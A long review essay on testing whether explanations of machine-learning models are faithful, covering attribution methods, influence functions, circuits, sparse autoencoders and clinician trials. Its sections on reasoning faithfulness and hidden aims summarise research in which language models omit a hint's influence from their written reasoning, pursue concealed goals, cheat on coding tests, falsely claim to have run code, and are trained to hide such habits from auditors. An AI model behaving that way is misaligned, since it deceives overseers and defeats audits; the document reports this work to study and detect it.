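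They also measured how much of a hint's effect passes through the written reasoning. To do this, they gave the model the original question without the hint, but with the reasoning it had written when the hint was present:

indirect effect = P(hinted answer | plain question, hinted reasoning) − P(hinted answer | plain question, plain reasoning)

For the professor hint, this effect differed reliably from zero for all three models on all three sets of questions, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor.

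This is good evidence that the written reasoning affected the model's answer. But suppose the manager's remark led the lender's model to focus on the applicant's delinquency, the delinquency then led to the refusal, and the reasoning never mentioned the remark. Every written step would have contributed to the refusal, yet the applicant still would not know that the remark had made the difference. That omission matters to her whether researchers call the reasoning unfaithful or merely incomplete.

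Another of their arguments is weaker. For one model, the chance that at least one answer mentioned the professor rose to about 90% when they drew 16 answers to the same question. They take such increases as a sign that a single answer is often incomplete, and argue that random mentions would not produce them. But a model that mentioned the professor at random in 13% of its answers would do so at least once in 16 attempts 89% of the time. Their automated judge was also poor. Only 36% of the answers it marked as mentioning a hint did so, and it found only 31% of the answers that did mention one. They repeated the test with dots on answers that contained no words from the hint and reached the same conclusion.

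*Thought Branches* (2025) proposes restarting the reasoning from different points and comparing the resulting answers. This could show whether a hint acts through one flawed step or through a slight bias that accumulates over many sentences.

Hint tests are narrow because the researcher knows both the cue and the answer it should produce. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) cite a training method that improved models' explanations by 35 percentage points in hint tests but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

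### Hidden aims and habits

Researchers can also train an aim or habit into a model and ask investigators to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues gave a model the hidden aim of pleasing reward models, the programs that score its outputs during training. Three of the four teams discovered this aim. Teams used sparse features alongside several other techniques, so their success does not show how much the features contributed.

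A team of people can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. Bricken, Wang and colleagues therefore used an AI investigator that could question the model, analyse data and use interpretability tools (*Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, 2025). It found the hidden aim in 13% of runs, and in 42% when the researchers pooled the findings of many parallel runs.

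Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built *AuditBench*, which made it possible to compare tools. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 habits, such as flattering the user or inventing citations. They taught each habit with either example conversations or invented documents that described it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to reveal it. The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, had ten guesses at the habit per run and succeeded if any was right.

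With ordinary chat alone, it succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%, and none of them needed access to the model's internals. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts for an unusual way of questioning the target:

- **Text completion** (58.0%) asks the target to continue a plain piece of text instead of replying in a chat.
- **User sampling** (53.2%) asks it to write the user's next message.
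- **Prefilling** (51.6%) supplies the first words of its reply.

One model, for example, gave Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. When it had to write the user's messages, it invented users who worked at Anthropic. This led the investigator to identify the habit in 14 or 15 of 16 runs, depending on how the researchers had instilled the habit. Without the helper, the three techniques did no better than ordinary chat.

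Tools that read or alter the model's activations helped mainly with the easiest targets, which had learned from documents and had the weaker training against disclosure. The tools raised the average success rate on these models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points on models with the stronger training. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit for any type of model, though they helped in particular cases. The investigator found one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 runs by chat alone, 8 of 16 with sparse autoencoder features, and 15 of 16 with text completion or prefilling. Using internal features therefore sometimes improved on ordinary questioning, but seldom on the best questioning methods.

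The investigator was responsible for some of these failures. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed the tests without solving the problems. The model's sparse features indicated competitive programming, but the investigator asked generic questions about puzzles. A more capable investigator might make better use of the same features.

Two later methods change the model to examine it. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) trains an add-on that makes a model report the behaviours it has learned, and it outperformed every earlier tool on AuditBench. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (Kane, Jiao and colleagues, 2026), the auditor trains a small share of the adjustable parameters on blatant examples of a suspected habit, expecting a model that already has the habit to learn it more easily. With 5% of these parameters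 trained, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B reached 64% of its fully trained score for falsely claiming to have run code, a habit other researchers had already found in it. It scored zero for two habits they had looked for but not found. The method also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the model they came from, although Kane and colleagues had selected ones that showed their habits clearly. The auditor has to suspect the habit first, and Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit.

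### Planted decision rules

In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) planted rules closer to the lender's formula. They trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions from ten fields, such as a car's colour and horsepower. Each model followed a decision tree that used one to four of the fields. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some to give a false one, and the rest were not trained to explain their decisions. An AI investigator saw ten decisions from a model, sometimes with the output of one tool, and had to infer the rule and predict 90 more.

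When a model's explanation of its rule was accurate, asking the model worked at least as well as any internal tool. When the explanation was missing or false, gradient-based attribution methods improved the predictions by 3 to 5 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders, circuit tracing and the logit lens, which translates a model's activations into words, gave no reliable benefit. Zhong and colleagues found that the gradient scores reflected whether a field affected the decision, whereas the other tools mostly reflected which fields and values were present. Those tools could show that the model represented the car's colour, but not that the colour affected its decision.

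Zhong and colleagues fixed the rule each model follows but not the circuit that computes it, and they do not assume that a model represents its rule as a tree. Their models can therefore be used to test whether a tool helps someone recover the rule, but not whether the steps in a circuit diagram are correct. Checking those steps would require knowing how the network computes its output, as researchers do with the small hand-built networks used to test attribution methods.

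### Whether planted behaviour resembles the real thing

The way researchers plant a habit affects how easily tools find it. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, trained 61 models of about a billion parameters to have one of three harmless habits, such as mentioning submarines whenever a conversation turned to military matters. They used seven training methods, adjusted so that each habit appeared about equally often, but the success of four internal tools still varied greatly with the method. Habits were often harder to find when the researchers mixed them into the model's ordinary training, which is more realistic than adding them afterwards, and much harder when a second model learned them from the first one's outputs. Sparse autoencoders gave so little valid signal that the researchers left them out of the main results.

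Planting a habit can also damage the model, which may make some tools look worse than they are. Wang, Bau and Wallace (*How to train your model organism*, 2026) found that 80 of the *Pando* models scored about 14% lower than the original model on chat quality. They then trained models on the same rules with a gentler method. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most. Its poor result in *Pando* may therefore partly reflect damage to the models, although this evidence is only a correlation.

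Some tools are themselves trained models, and training can make them worse at their task. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about another model's activations. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) reports that oracles trained on a model with a hidden concept became worse at detecting that concept.

Karvonen and colleagues collected odd behaviour from ordinary use rather than planting it, then edited the prompts to find its cause. For example, Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 attempts, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the parameters a and b. An AI predictor then read the original conversation and judged whether such an edit would change the behaviour. Activation oracles, sparse autoencoders and a tool that describes activations in prose did not improve its predictions. This held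 for predictors from three companies. The tools often showed both the cause and the behaviour, but almost never the link between them. The prose descriptions stated the link for only 0.6% of the edits that had changed the behaviour.

The predictors could only read activations. Changing the activations could have brought them close to running the experiment whose result they were meant to predict. The finding is therefore not evidence against activation patching or other methods that intervene in the network.

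### Edited sentences

Researchers can create a known cause on a smaller scale by editing a sentence. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) tested whether SHAP could identify the sparse features affected by an edit. They used GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features at one layer. A separate classifier used those features to predict whether a film review was positive, and SHAP divided the classifier's output among the features.

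The researchers used 100 pairs of sentences. In some they deleted the only word that expressed a sentiment, and in others they added a positive or negative clause to a neutral sentence. They measured how well SHAP ranked the sparse features whose activation had changed, compared with randomly chosen features. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 means that SHAP ranked all the changed features higher. SHAP scored 0.79 for insertions but only 0.52 for deletions.

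Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion changes many features, each by too little to detect. The choice of reference may be a simpler explanation. They computed the attributions on the edited sentence, where a feature that responded to the deleted word may no longer be active. Most sparse features are inactive in most sentences, so its activation would then be close to the reference value and SHAP would give it almost no weight. An auditor who wants to know what a missing word would have done should use the complete sentence as the reference. Xie and Al-Moubayed avoided that reference because it would have made the scores almost proportional to the changes they were trying to detect.

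They also compared attributions with the effect of changing each feature inside GPT-2. With a nonlinear classifier, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and a simpler gradient method agreed fairly well with one another, with rank correlations of 0.42 to 0.80. But their correlation with the size of the measured effects was at most 0.28, and none reliably predicted the direction of the effects. Agreement between methods is therefore poor evidence that they are right. The design may explain part of the mismatch, because the attributions were for the separate classifier, while the measured effects were on how likely GPT-2 was to predict "wonderful" rather than "awful" as the next word.

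### Training text with a known property

For influence functions, the planted cause is a set of training sentences that contain a certain grammatical construction or fact. Sindlinger and colleagues trained one model with such sentences and another without them, then kept only the test items that the first model got right and the second got wrong. For these items, an influence function should rank the removed sentences near the top.

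To isolate the property, they subtracted each training sentence's influence on an incorrect test sentence, such as "The boy hurt herself", from its influence on the correct one, "The boy hurt himself". The score was the share of the ten highest-ranked training sentences that had the property. They compared three approximations:

- **GradSim** ignores the curvature of the loss and simply compares gradients. It was consistently the weakest.
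- **TrackStar** estimates the curvature from compressed gradients. It did best on facts.
- **K-FAC**, the layer-by-layer approximation, did best on all four grammatical constructions and came close to TrackStar on facts.

Scores depended more on the property tested than on the approximation used. They reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "himself". They did not exceed 51% for two other constructions, including the use of words like "anymore" after a negative. For facts, scores reached 35% in a corpus of openly licensed text and 26% in Wikipedia.

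Keyword search with BM25 scored 100% on reflexives, because the correct and incorrect sentences differed only in the word it had to find. It did worse than the best influence function on facts, but the test put it at a disadvantage by subtracting the ranking for the incorrect sentence from the ranking for the correct one. If the two sentences place Paris in France and in Germany, "Paris" cancels out and BM25 searches for any mention of France. It improved substantially when given only the correct sentence.

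A low score does not always mean an influence function was wrong. A sentence such as "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could have helped the model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". For facts learned from Wikipedia, only 19% of K-FAC's top sentences named both entities, such as Paris and France, while 66% named just one. The researchers had also removed many sentences that named only the less common entity. Their absence could have contributed to the second model's failure, but the scoring counted those sentences as misses.

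The evidence on facts is also more limited than the benchmark's size suggests. Removing the relevant sentences reduced accuracy by less than four percentage points, which left only 52 suitable facts in the openly licensed text and 261 in Wikipedia. The researchers used only small models with GPT-2's design and trained each version once.

An auditor investigating a real output would usually have no incorrect counterpart to subtract. Ranking by influence on the correct sentence alone gave similar results for the "There are" sentences and for facts, but did not find the relevant training sentences for reflexives and words like "anymore".

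## Tests that alter inputs, models or training sets and measure the response

An auditor can check the explanation of a real refusal by altering the input, the model or the training data and measuring the effect. She can run these response tests even though the refusal has no planted cause to compare with the explanation.

### Removing and keeping features

If an explanation names the right features, the score should fall when the auditor removes them and hold up when she keeps only them. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency measure these two effects. Let x be the case, s a score that supports the decision, and R the set of features that the explanation names:

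comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(x with only R)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency, because both formulas measure how far the score falls.

Infidelity tests the sizes of the attributions. It makes many changes I to the input and compares the fall in score that the attributions φ predict with the real one:

infidelity = average of (φ·I − [s(x) − s(x − I)])²

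Here φ·I multiplies each attribution by the change in its feature and adds up the results. Low infidelity is good.

The table applies these measures to three explanations of the refused applicant's log-odds of 1.5. The first comes from removing each factor separately, the second uses Shapley values, and the third assigns the whole joint penalty to short history. The auditor removes a factor by giving it the reference applicant's value. For infidelity, she does this to one factor at a time.

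| Attributions (history, utilisation, delinquency, inquiries) | Top two factors | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 4, 3, 2.5 | History, utilisation | 0 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 2, 2, 3, 2.5 | Delinquency, inquiries | 2 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 4, 0, 3, 2.5 | History, delinquency | 4 | 6.5 | 7 |

Each explanation ranks first on one measure but not on another. The third is hard to defend, since utilisation matters exactly as much as history, but it has the highest comprehensiveness. Removing history already cancels the joint penalty, so adding utilisation to the list does not raise the score. Shanklin and colleagues use a different four-feature model to prove that any two of these measures can rank a pair of explanations in opposite orders.

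Infidelity also depends on which changes the auditor tries. If she resets all four factors at once, the first explanation predicts a fall of 13.5 instead of the true 9.5, a squared error of 16. The other two explanations predict the fall exactly.

A deletion curve avoids fixing the length of the list. The auditor removes features one at a time, starting with the highest-ranked, and records the score after each step. A good ranking makes the score fall quickly, which leaves a small area under the curve. A related measure, the area over the perturbation curve, averages the falls:

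AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σ [s(x) − s(x without the top k features)]

where the sum runs from k = 0 to L. For the three explanations in the table it is 4.9, 5.5 and 6.0, the same order as comprehensiveness. An insertion curve works in the other direction, restoring features to a blurred or blank input in order of rank, and a good ranking makes the score rise quickly.

### Unfamiliar inputs and retraining

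All these measures run the model on altered inputs which, like LIME's copies, may be unlike anything in its training data. If the score falls for a photograph with hundreds of grey patches, for example, the cause may be the lost information or the strangeness of the picture.

The same problem arises with the borrowers whose delinquencies and debt-collection records always occur together. Deleting only the delinquency produces a borrower with a collection record and no delinquency, a combination no past borrower had. The lender's formula would subtract 3. A neural network trained on the same borrowers could return almost anything, because its training did not constrain its output for that combination.

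In 2019, Hooker and colleagues removed from every training and test image the pixels that an attribution method ranked highest, trained a new network on the altered images, and measured how much accuracy fell. Because the new network was trained on altered images, their unfamiliarity could not explain the fall. Several popular attribution methods did no better in this test than a random choice of pixels.

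Retraining without a feature tests a different model from the deployed one. If the lender deleted the delinquency column and refitted its formula, the new formula would apply the penalty of 3 to the collection record instead, and every past borrower would keep the same score. The test would therefore give the delinquency no importance, although the deployed formula uses it and ignores the collection record. Retraining shows whether the rest of the data can replace a feature, which helps a developer decide what data to collect, but it can't show whether the delinquency counted against our applicant.

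### Randomising the model

In 2018 Adebayo and colleagues suggested a check for heatmaps that needs less computation: replace a network's trained parameters with random numbers and compute the heatmap again. If the heatmap reflects what the network learned, it should change. An edge detector would fail this check because its output doesn't depend on the network's parameters. Some heatmaps, including those from Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative signals as they pass back through the network, hardly changed even when the researchers had randomised the upper layers.

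A related check keeps the network unchanged and tests whether the explanation changes when a different class is explained. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (Kavak and Wachinger, 2026) included this check in a comparison of 15 attribution methods. Guided Backpropagation's maps for the right class and a randomly chosen wrong one had a similarity of 0.98, where 1 means identical. Yet its highest-scoring pixel lay on the pictured object 84% of the time, so the maps would probably look convincing to a person.

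These two checks can rule a method out but cannot show that it is right, because a map of random noise, regenerated each time, would pass both.

### Scoring circuits

To test a circuit, researchers intervene inside the network. Ablation disables a component, for example by setting its output to zero, while patching replaces the output with its value from a second input. A common way to score a circuit C is to patch everything outside it and compute

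f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to another, N is the whole network, and ∅ is the network with everything patched. If f is 1, the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference, and if f is 0, the circuit contributes nothing.

The same circuit can get a perfect score or a score of 0, depending on the second input. One of the lender's two networks adds 4 for a short history and has a unit that cancels this penalty when utilisation is low. Suppose a researcher leaves that unit out of the circuit and uses the log-odds as m. If the second input is the clean reference applicant, the unit is 0 in both runs and f = (1.5 + 8)/(1.5 + 8) = 1. If the second input is a copy of our applicant with low utilisation, patching sets the unit to 1, the circuit's log-odds drop to −2.5, and f = (−2.5 + 2.5)/(1.5 + 2.5) = 0.

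*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports a public competition on a benchmark that fixes the second input for every prompt. The benchmark's models have up to 8 billion parameters. One measure is the area between f and 1 for circuits that keep 0.1% to 50% of the network's connections, so a perfect score is 0.

In one task the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Randomly chosen circuits scored 0.69 to 0.75 on the four models, where lower is better, and the best method for each model scored between 0.01 and 0.03. On harder school science questions, the best score for Llama 3.1 was 0.18. Results also transferred poorly between models. A method that follows whole paths through the network scored 0.02 for GPT-2 on the sentence about Mary but 0.57 for Qwen 2.5, not much better than a randomly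 chosen circuit.

On the benchmark's other measure, the area under f, higher is always better. One method scored 2.43 for GPT-2, so some of the circuits it found favoured the right answer more strongly than the whole model did. A circuit can do this by leaving out components that favour the wrong answer. Arad and colleagues suggest using this measure to search for the parts that make a model perform well, and the distance from 1 to explain everything the model does. An auditor investigating a bad decision needs the distance from 1, because the components that favoured the wrong answer are part of the explanation.

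A circuit can also fit the prompts researchers used to choose it but fail on others. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) therefore separates a circuit's score on a validation set from how well it reproduces the full model's answers to unseen prompts.

Ablating a component may change nothing even if the component matters, because another part of the network can do the same job. *Architecture, Not Scale* (2026) studied three kinds of circuit in six models. In models with grouped-query attention, where several attention heads share part of their computation to save memory, the circuits sat in one or two heads and broke cleanly when ablated. In models without this sharing, the same kinds of circuit were spread out and resisted ablation. With only six models, the effect of the attention design is hard to separate from other differences between them.

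### Sparse features against simpler tools

A sparse autoencoder takes a lot of compute to train, so researchers compare it with a probe, a linear classifier that learns from labelled examples to detect a concept in a model's activations. Probes usually detect concepts more accurately. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) generated artificial activations from known features and measured detection with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed detections and false alarms. Probes scored 0.974 on the most common of these features, and the best sparse autoencoder scored about 0.88.

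Results on real networks are similar. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a probe predicted whether a physics model would misjudge a particle's direction with a score of 0.925 (chance is 0.5), but no single sparse feature passed the researchers' tests for that task. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, describes a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues in which sparse features appeared to outperform ordinary probes when the researchers pooled the features over a whole text. The advantage shrank once the probes could also use the whole text.

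These comparisons are somewhat unfair to autoencoders, which learn without labels and can find concepts nobody thought to look for. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes a more troubling comparison, with autoencoders whose feature directions stayed fixed at random values. This test resembles the randomisation check for heatmaps.

| Measure | Trained directions | Random directions |
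|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variation reconstructed | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Accuracy at detecting concepts from one feature | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Accuracy at detecting concepts from five features | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| Success at changing the output by editing features | 0.53 | 0.49 |

Training the directions greatly improved reconstruction but had much less effect on detection and editing. An accuracy of 77% for a single feature is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless the paper also reports the score with random directions.

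Detecting a concept in a model's representation does not show whether the concept affects the model's decision. It may have no effect, as in the tests with planted decision rules. To find out, a researcher has to change the representation and rerun the model, as in the editing test.

### Leaving training cases out

For training-data attribution, the direct test is to remove a case, retrain, and compare the change in the output with the estimate. Single cases usually have effects too small to distinguish from the randomness of training, so researchers often remove many at once. The linear datamodelling score, which Park and colleagues used to evaluate TRAK, works as follows:

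1. Draw many random subsets of the training data, for example half of it each time.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the case of interest.
3. Predict each output by adding up the attributions of the training cases in the subset.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and the actual outputs.

A score of 1 means that the attributions put the retrained models in exactly the right order, and 0 means that the predicted order is uncorrelated with the actual one. Because the score uses only ranks, errors in size don't affect it unless they change the order. For the numbers 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, the influence function underestimated the effect of removing the 10, but it would still score 1 on subsets of three numbers, because subsets with higher means also have higher predicted totals.

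In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) looked for the source of errors in methods that follow the training run. As a benchmark, they reran training with one case left out of a single update and everything else unchanged. The largest error they could correct came from the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Existing methods assume plain gradient descent, but developers train most modern models with AdamW, which uses running averages of past gradients to rescale each parameter's step. Removing a case therefore also changes the size of later steps, which the usual formula ignores.

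Correcting the formula raised the rank correlation between estimated and actual effects:

| Model | Learning rate | Formula for plain gradient descent | Formula for AdamW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional image network | 10⁻³ | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| Small convolutional image network | 10⁻⁵ | 0.53 | 0.79 |
| GPT-2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.16 | 0.28 |
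| Llama 3.2 (1 billion parameters) | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.33 | 0.67 |

The first row shows the largest relative improvement in the study, but a correlation of 0.09 is still almost useless. Most of the remaining error came from treating a curved response as a straight line. This error grew with the learning rate and the number of updates still to come, so the estimates were least reliable for cases the model saw early in training. Deng and colleagues also derived a warning signal that needs no retraining. In their tests on small image networks, it had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error.

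The benchmark measures the effect of leaving a case out of one update. The same case may appear in other updates, so the result doesn't show how the model would have turned out if the developer had never collected that case.

### Deleting influential examples or rewriting them

Even a good ranking of training examples may be of little use for changing a model. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that most increased or decreased four language models' tendency to decline unanswerable questions. They then retrained the models with 2.5% of the examples deleted, doubled in weight or rewritten. Deleting and doubling had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. Rewriting the examples, by keeping each question but replacing its answer with a refusal to guess, raised the refusal rate on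 unanswerable questions by 14 to 21 percentage points for the better of the two selected groups and by at most 5.5 points for random examples.

A second experiment, on refusing harmful requests, allows a direct comparison. The unmodified 7-billion-parameter model scored 0.841 on a standard set of such requests.

| Change to the training data | Examples that supposedly encourage refusal | Examples that supposedly discourage it | Random examples |
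|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.806 |
| Double the weight | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.853 |
| Rewrite the answers to comply | 0.416 | 0.584 | 0.631 |

According to the influence scores, deleting the first group of training examples should have weakened refusal and deleting the second should have strengthened it. Both deletions lowered the refusal score by the same small amount, and deleting random examples lowered it more. Doubling either group moved the score in the opposite direction from the prediction. Rewriting the examples in the first group to show compliance cut the score roughly in half.

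Luo and colleagues conclude that influence functions find examples with a lot of leverage, and that changing an example's weight doesn't use that leverage. This seems right as advice to a developer. But rewriting an example gives the model new information, so the result doesn't show that the original example shaped the model's behaviour. Deleting the example tests that, and the influence scores did badly on the deletion test.

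Attribution methods also give conflicting results. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compared 12 methods on 35 fine-tuned language models. The methods used gradients, the model's internal states, a separate model's representation of meaning, or shared words. The rankings of training examples from gradient methods were almost uncorrelated with those from methods based on a separate model.

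The researchers also tested whether one method's scores could predict which of two training examples another method would rank higher. Random guessing would be right half the time. Accuracy was consistently above 75% only when both methods used the same kind of information. When they used different kinds, it exceeded 65% only for methods based on word overlap paired with methods based on representations of meaning.

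Between influence functions and simpler gradient methods, predictions of pairs were good, but whole rankings were almost uncorrelated. Schoenegger and Roth take this to mean that methods can agree on pairs without agreeing overall. A less comforting explanation is that the two methods' orders matched for some outputs and were reversed for others. The predictor had one input and was fitted separately for each output, so it could do little more than keep the first method's order or reverse it. It would therefore be accurate in both cases, while the correlations would average out near zero. If so, a developer who wants to know whether an example helped or harmed could not use one method in place of the other.

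### Disagreement between methods and between measures

Krishna and colleagues named the "disagreement problem" in 2022, after finding that attribution methods often disagreed about the same prediction and that data scientists tended to resolve these disagreements with improvised rules of thumb. One of their measures is the share of top-ranked features that two explanations have in common. For our applicant, that share is zero for the top two factors, because Shapley values and removing one factor at a time pick out different pairs.

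Measures of faithfulness also disagree with one another, so they do not settle such disputes. Shanklin and colleagues cite a 2020 study by Tomsett and colleagues, who applied reliability tests from psychology to measures of heatmap quality and found that the measures did not all capture the same notion of fidelity. Kavak and Wachinger's comparison, which applied nine measures to image classifiers on three datasets, illustrates this disagreement. The table gives average results for five of the measures.

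| Method | Area under deletion curve (low is good) | Area under insertion curve (high is good) | Correlation with output changes (high is good) | Top pixel on the object | Similarity between classes (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, ignoring sign | 0.280 | 0.346 | 0.01 | 67% | 0.56 |
| Gradient × input | 0.199 | 0.293 | 0.07 | 69% | 0.62 |
| Guided Backpropagation (one of two networks) | 0.171 | 0.154 | 0.00 | 84% | 0.98 |
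| Integrated Gradients, black reference | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.02 | 71% | 0.61 |
| Integrated Gradients, generated path | 0.136 | 0.335 | 0.07 | 79% | 0.58 |
| Integrated Gradients, 16 noise references | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.21 | 85% | 0.40 |

Multiplying the gradient by the input scores better than the plain gradient on the deletion curve but worse on the insertion curve, so a developer who reported only one curve could justify either method. The correlation column shows how closely the total attribution of random groups of pixels matches the change in output when those pixels are removed. The correlation is low for every method, so a heatmap can evidently rank pixels fairly well even when its values are poor predictors of how much the output will change.

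Kavak and Wachinger tested methods that replace the straight path of Integrated Gradients with a curved one produced by an image generator, so that the images along the way look more natural. These methods had done better than the original, but they changed both the path and the black reference image it starts from. To separate the two changes, Kavak and Wachinger kept each generated starting image and straightened the path. With one generator, the straight path did significantly better than the curved one in 33 of 48 comparisons and worse in 3. With the other, it did better in 10 and worse in 13. They then dropped the generator and started from a single image of random noise. This did better than the first generator in 40 of the 48 comparisons and worse in none, and better than the second in 23 and worse in 5. Most of the earlier gain therefore seems to have come from abandoning the black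 reference image.

The tests may partly explain the size of the winner's lead. The deletion tests fill gaps with the average colour of the training images, which is usually close to mid-grey in photographs. The noise is also centred on mid-grey, while black is much further away, so an explanation may score well partly because its reference resembles the filler. That would not explain the winner's lead in placing its top pixel on the object or in distinguishing between classes.

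### What the use has to settle

Shanklin and colleagues offer a general account of why the measures conflict. They show that eight of them have the same structure and differ in three choices:

- which altered inputs to compare with the original case
- what counts as a favourable response from the model
- how to combine the responses into one number

Comprehensiveness measures the fall in the score after removing one set of features, while AOPC uses a series of sets. Infidelity tests whether the predicted and actual falls agree.

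Shanklin and colleagues reject the idea that the measures are imperfect estimates of a single quantity, and the loan example supports them. The 7 and the 6.5 in the first table contain no measurement error, so more precise arithmetic would not make the two measures agree. They also argue that researchers do not hold rival ideas of faithfulness, since all eight measures check a claim about the model against the model's own outputs. The problem, as with a bare list of reasons, is that an explanation's claim is seldom explicit and can be determined only from the explanation's purpose.

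Changing one factor at a time suits a notice meant to help our applicant spot an error in her file. Shapley values are suited to explaining the whole gap.

No single rule follows from this, even for refusal notices. Suppose the lender applied the penalty of 4 for either a short history or high utilisation, instead of requiring both. Correcting only one would leave the penalty in place, so a test that changes one factor at a time would give both a weight of zero, although together they lower her score by 4 points. Shanklin and colleagues use this kind of case to argue against simply switching to single-factor tests. They leave open how a lender should treat joint effects when choosing which reasons to disclose. One American bank has proposed its own procedure for this.

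Using their account, an auditor can ask for the three choices and the reason for each. She should ask before anyone computes the scores, because a firm that can pick its measure afterwards can usually find one that favours its explanation.

The account covers only measures that compare the outputs of a fixed model, so it excludes retraining and tests of circuits. An explanation of why the lender refused our applicant would therefore score the same on all eight measures whether the lender used its formula, the table or the network. To find out whether an explanation describes the steps inside the network, an engineer has to intervene in the network itself.

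## Experiments on whether explanations help people

An explanation can describe a model accurately without helping the person who reads it. In a 2023 trial by Jabbour and colleagues, 457 hospital clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure with advice from AI models, some of which were deliberately biased. One predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps. Malcom and Smith report in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* that these heatmaps showed the biased models were relying on irrelevant information, such as low bone density.

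Without a model, the clinicians were right 73% of the time. A normal model raised this to 75.9%, or 77.4% with heatmaps. A biased model lowered it to 61.7%, or 63.9% with heatmaps, and that last improvement could easily be due to chance. A heatmap that points to bone density helps only a reader who knows that models take shortcuts and can recognise a shortcut. According to AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, two-thirds of the clinicians had not known that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics.

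### What experiments can measure

Researchers can test whether an explanation helps people to do any of the following:

- **Predict the model.** Participants guess the output before they see it, and the error is the distance between the guess and the output.
- **Notice its mistakes.** Participants see cases that the model gets wrong, and researchers record how far they depart from its answer.
- **Rely on it appropriately.** Participants should follow the model when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong.
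- **Find a change that would alter the decision.** Our refused applicant has to do this when she chooses between paying down her balances and waiting for old inquiries to drop off her file.

Appropriate reliance is easy to confuse with agreement. Suppose a doctor answers yes-or-no questions with the help of a model that is right in a share p of cases. If she follows a share a of its right answers and a share b of its wrong ones, then

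accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × (1 − b)

If a model is right 80% of the time, a doctor who follows 70% of its correct answers and 70% of its wrong ones has an accuracy of 62%. If an explanation persuades her to follow 80% of each, her accuracy rises to 68%, although she has become no better at telling good advice from bad. An experiment therefore has to report separately how often people follow correct advice and how often they follow wrong advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reported a benefit, but the researchers showed participants only correct advice, so they could not measure how often participants would follow wrong advice.

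Another common measure, the weight of advice, has the same limitation. It is the change in a person's estimate divided by the gap between their first estimate and the model's prediction. Someone who values a flat at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has a weight of advice of 0.5, whether or not the prediction was accurate.

Questionnaires about trust and satisfaction measure these outcomes even less directly. Our applicant might be satisfied with a notice that wrongly blamed her income. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians assessed explanations. Attributions such as heatmaps often improved the clinicians' opinion of the system, but their effect on decisions was much less clear.

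### Simple models in plain view

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) describes the best-known experiments on readable models, which involved 3,800 people. Participants received a linear model of New York apartment prices that used either two or eight features and either displayed or hid its coefficients. Every participant saw the same apartments, and the models' predictions were identical on nearly all of them, so any difference in behaviour came from the presentation.

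People who saw the two-feature model with its coefficients were clearly the best at predicting its output. They did not follow the model's predictions any more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box, although doing so would have made them more accurate. In the first experiment, they did report slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

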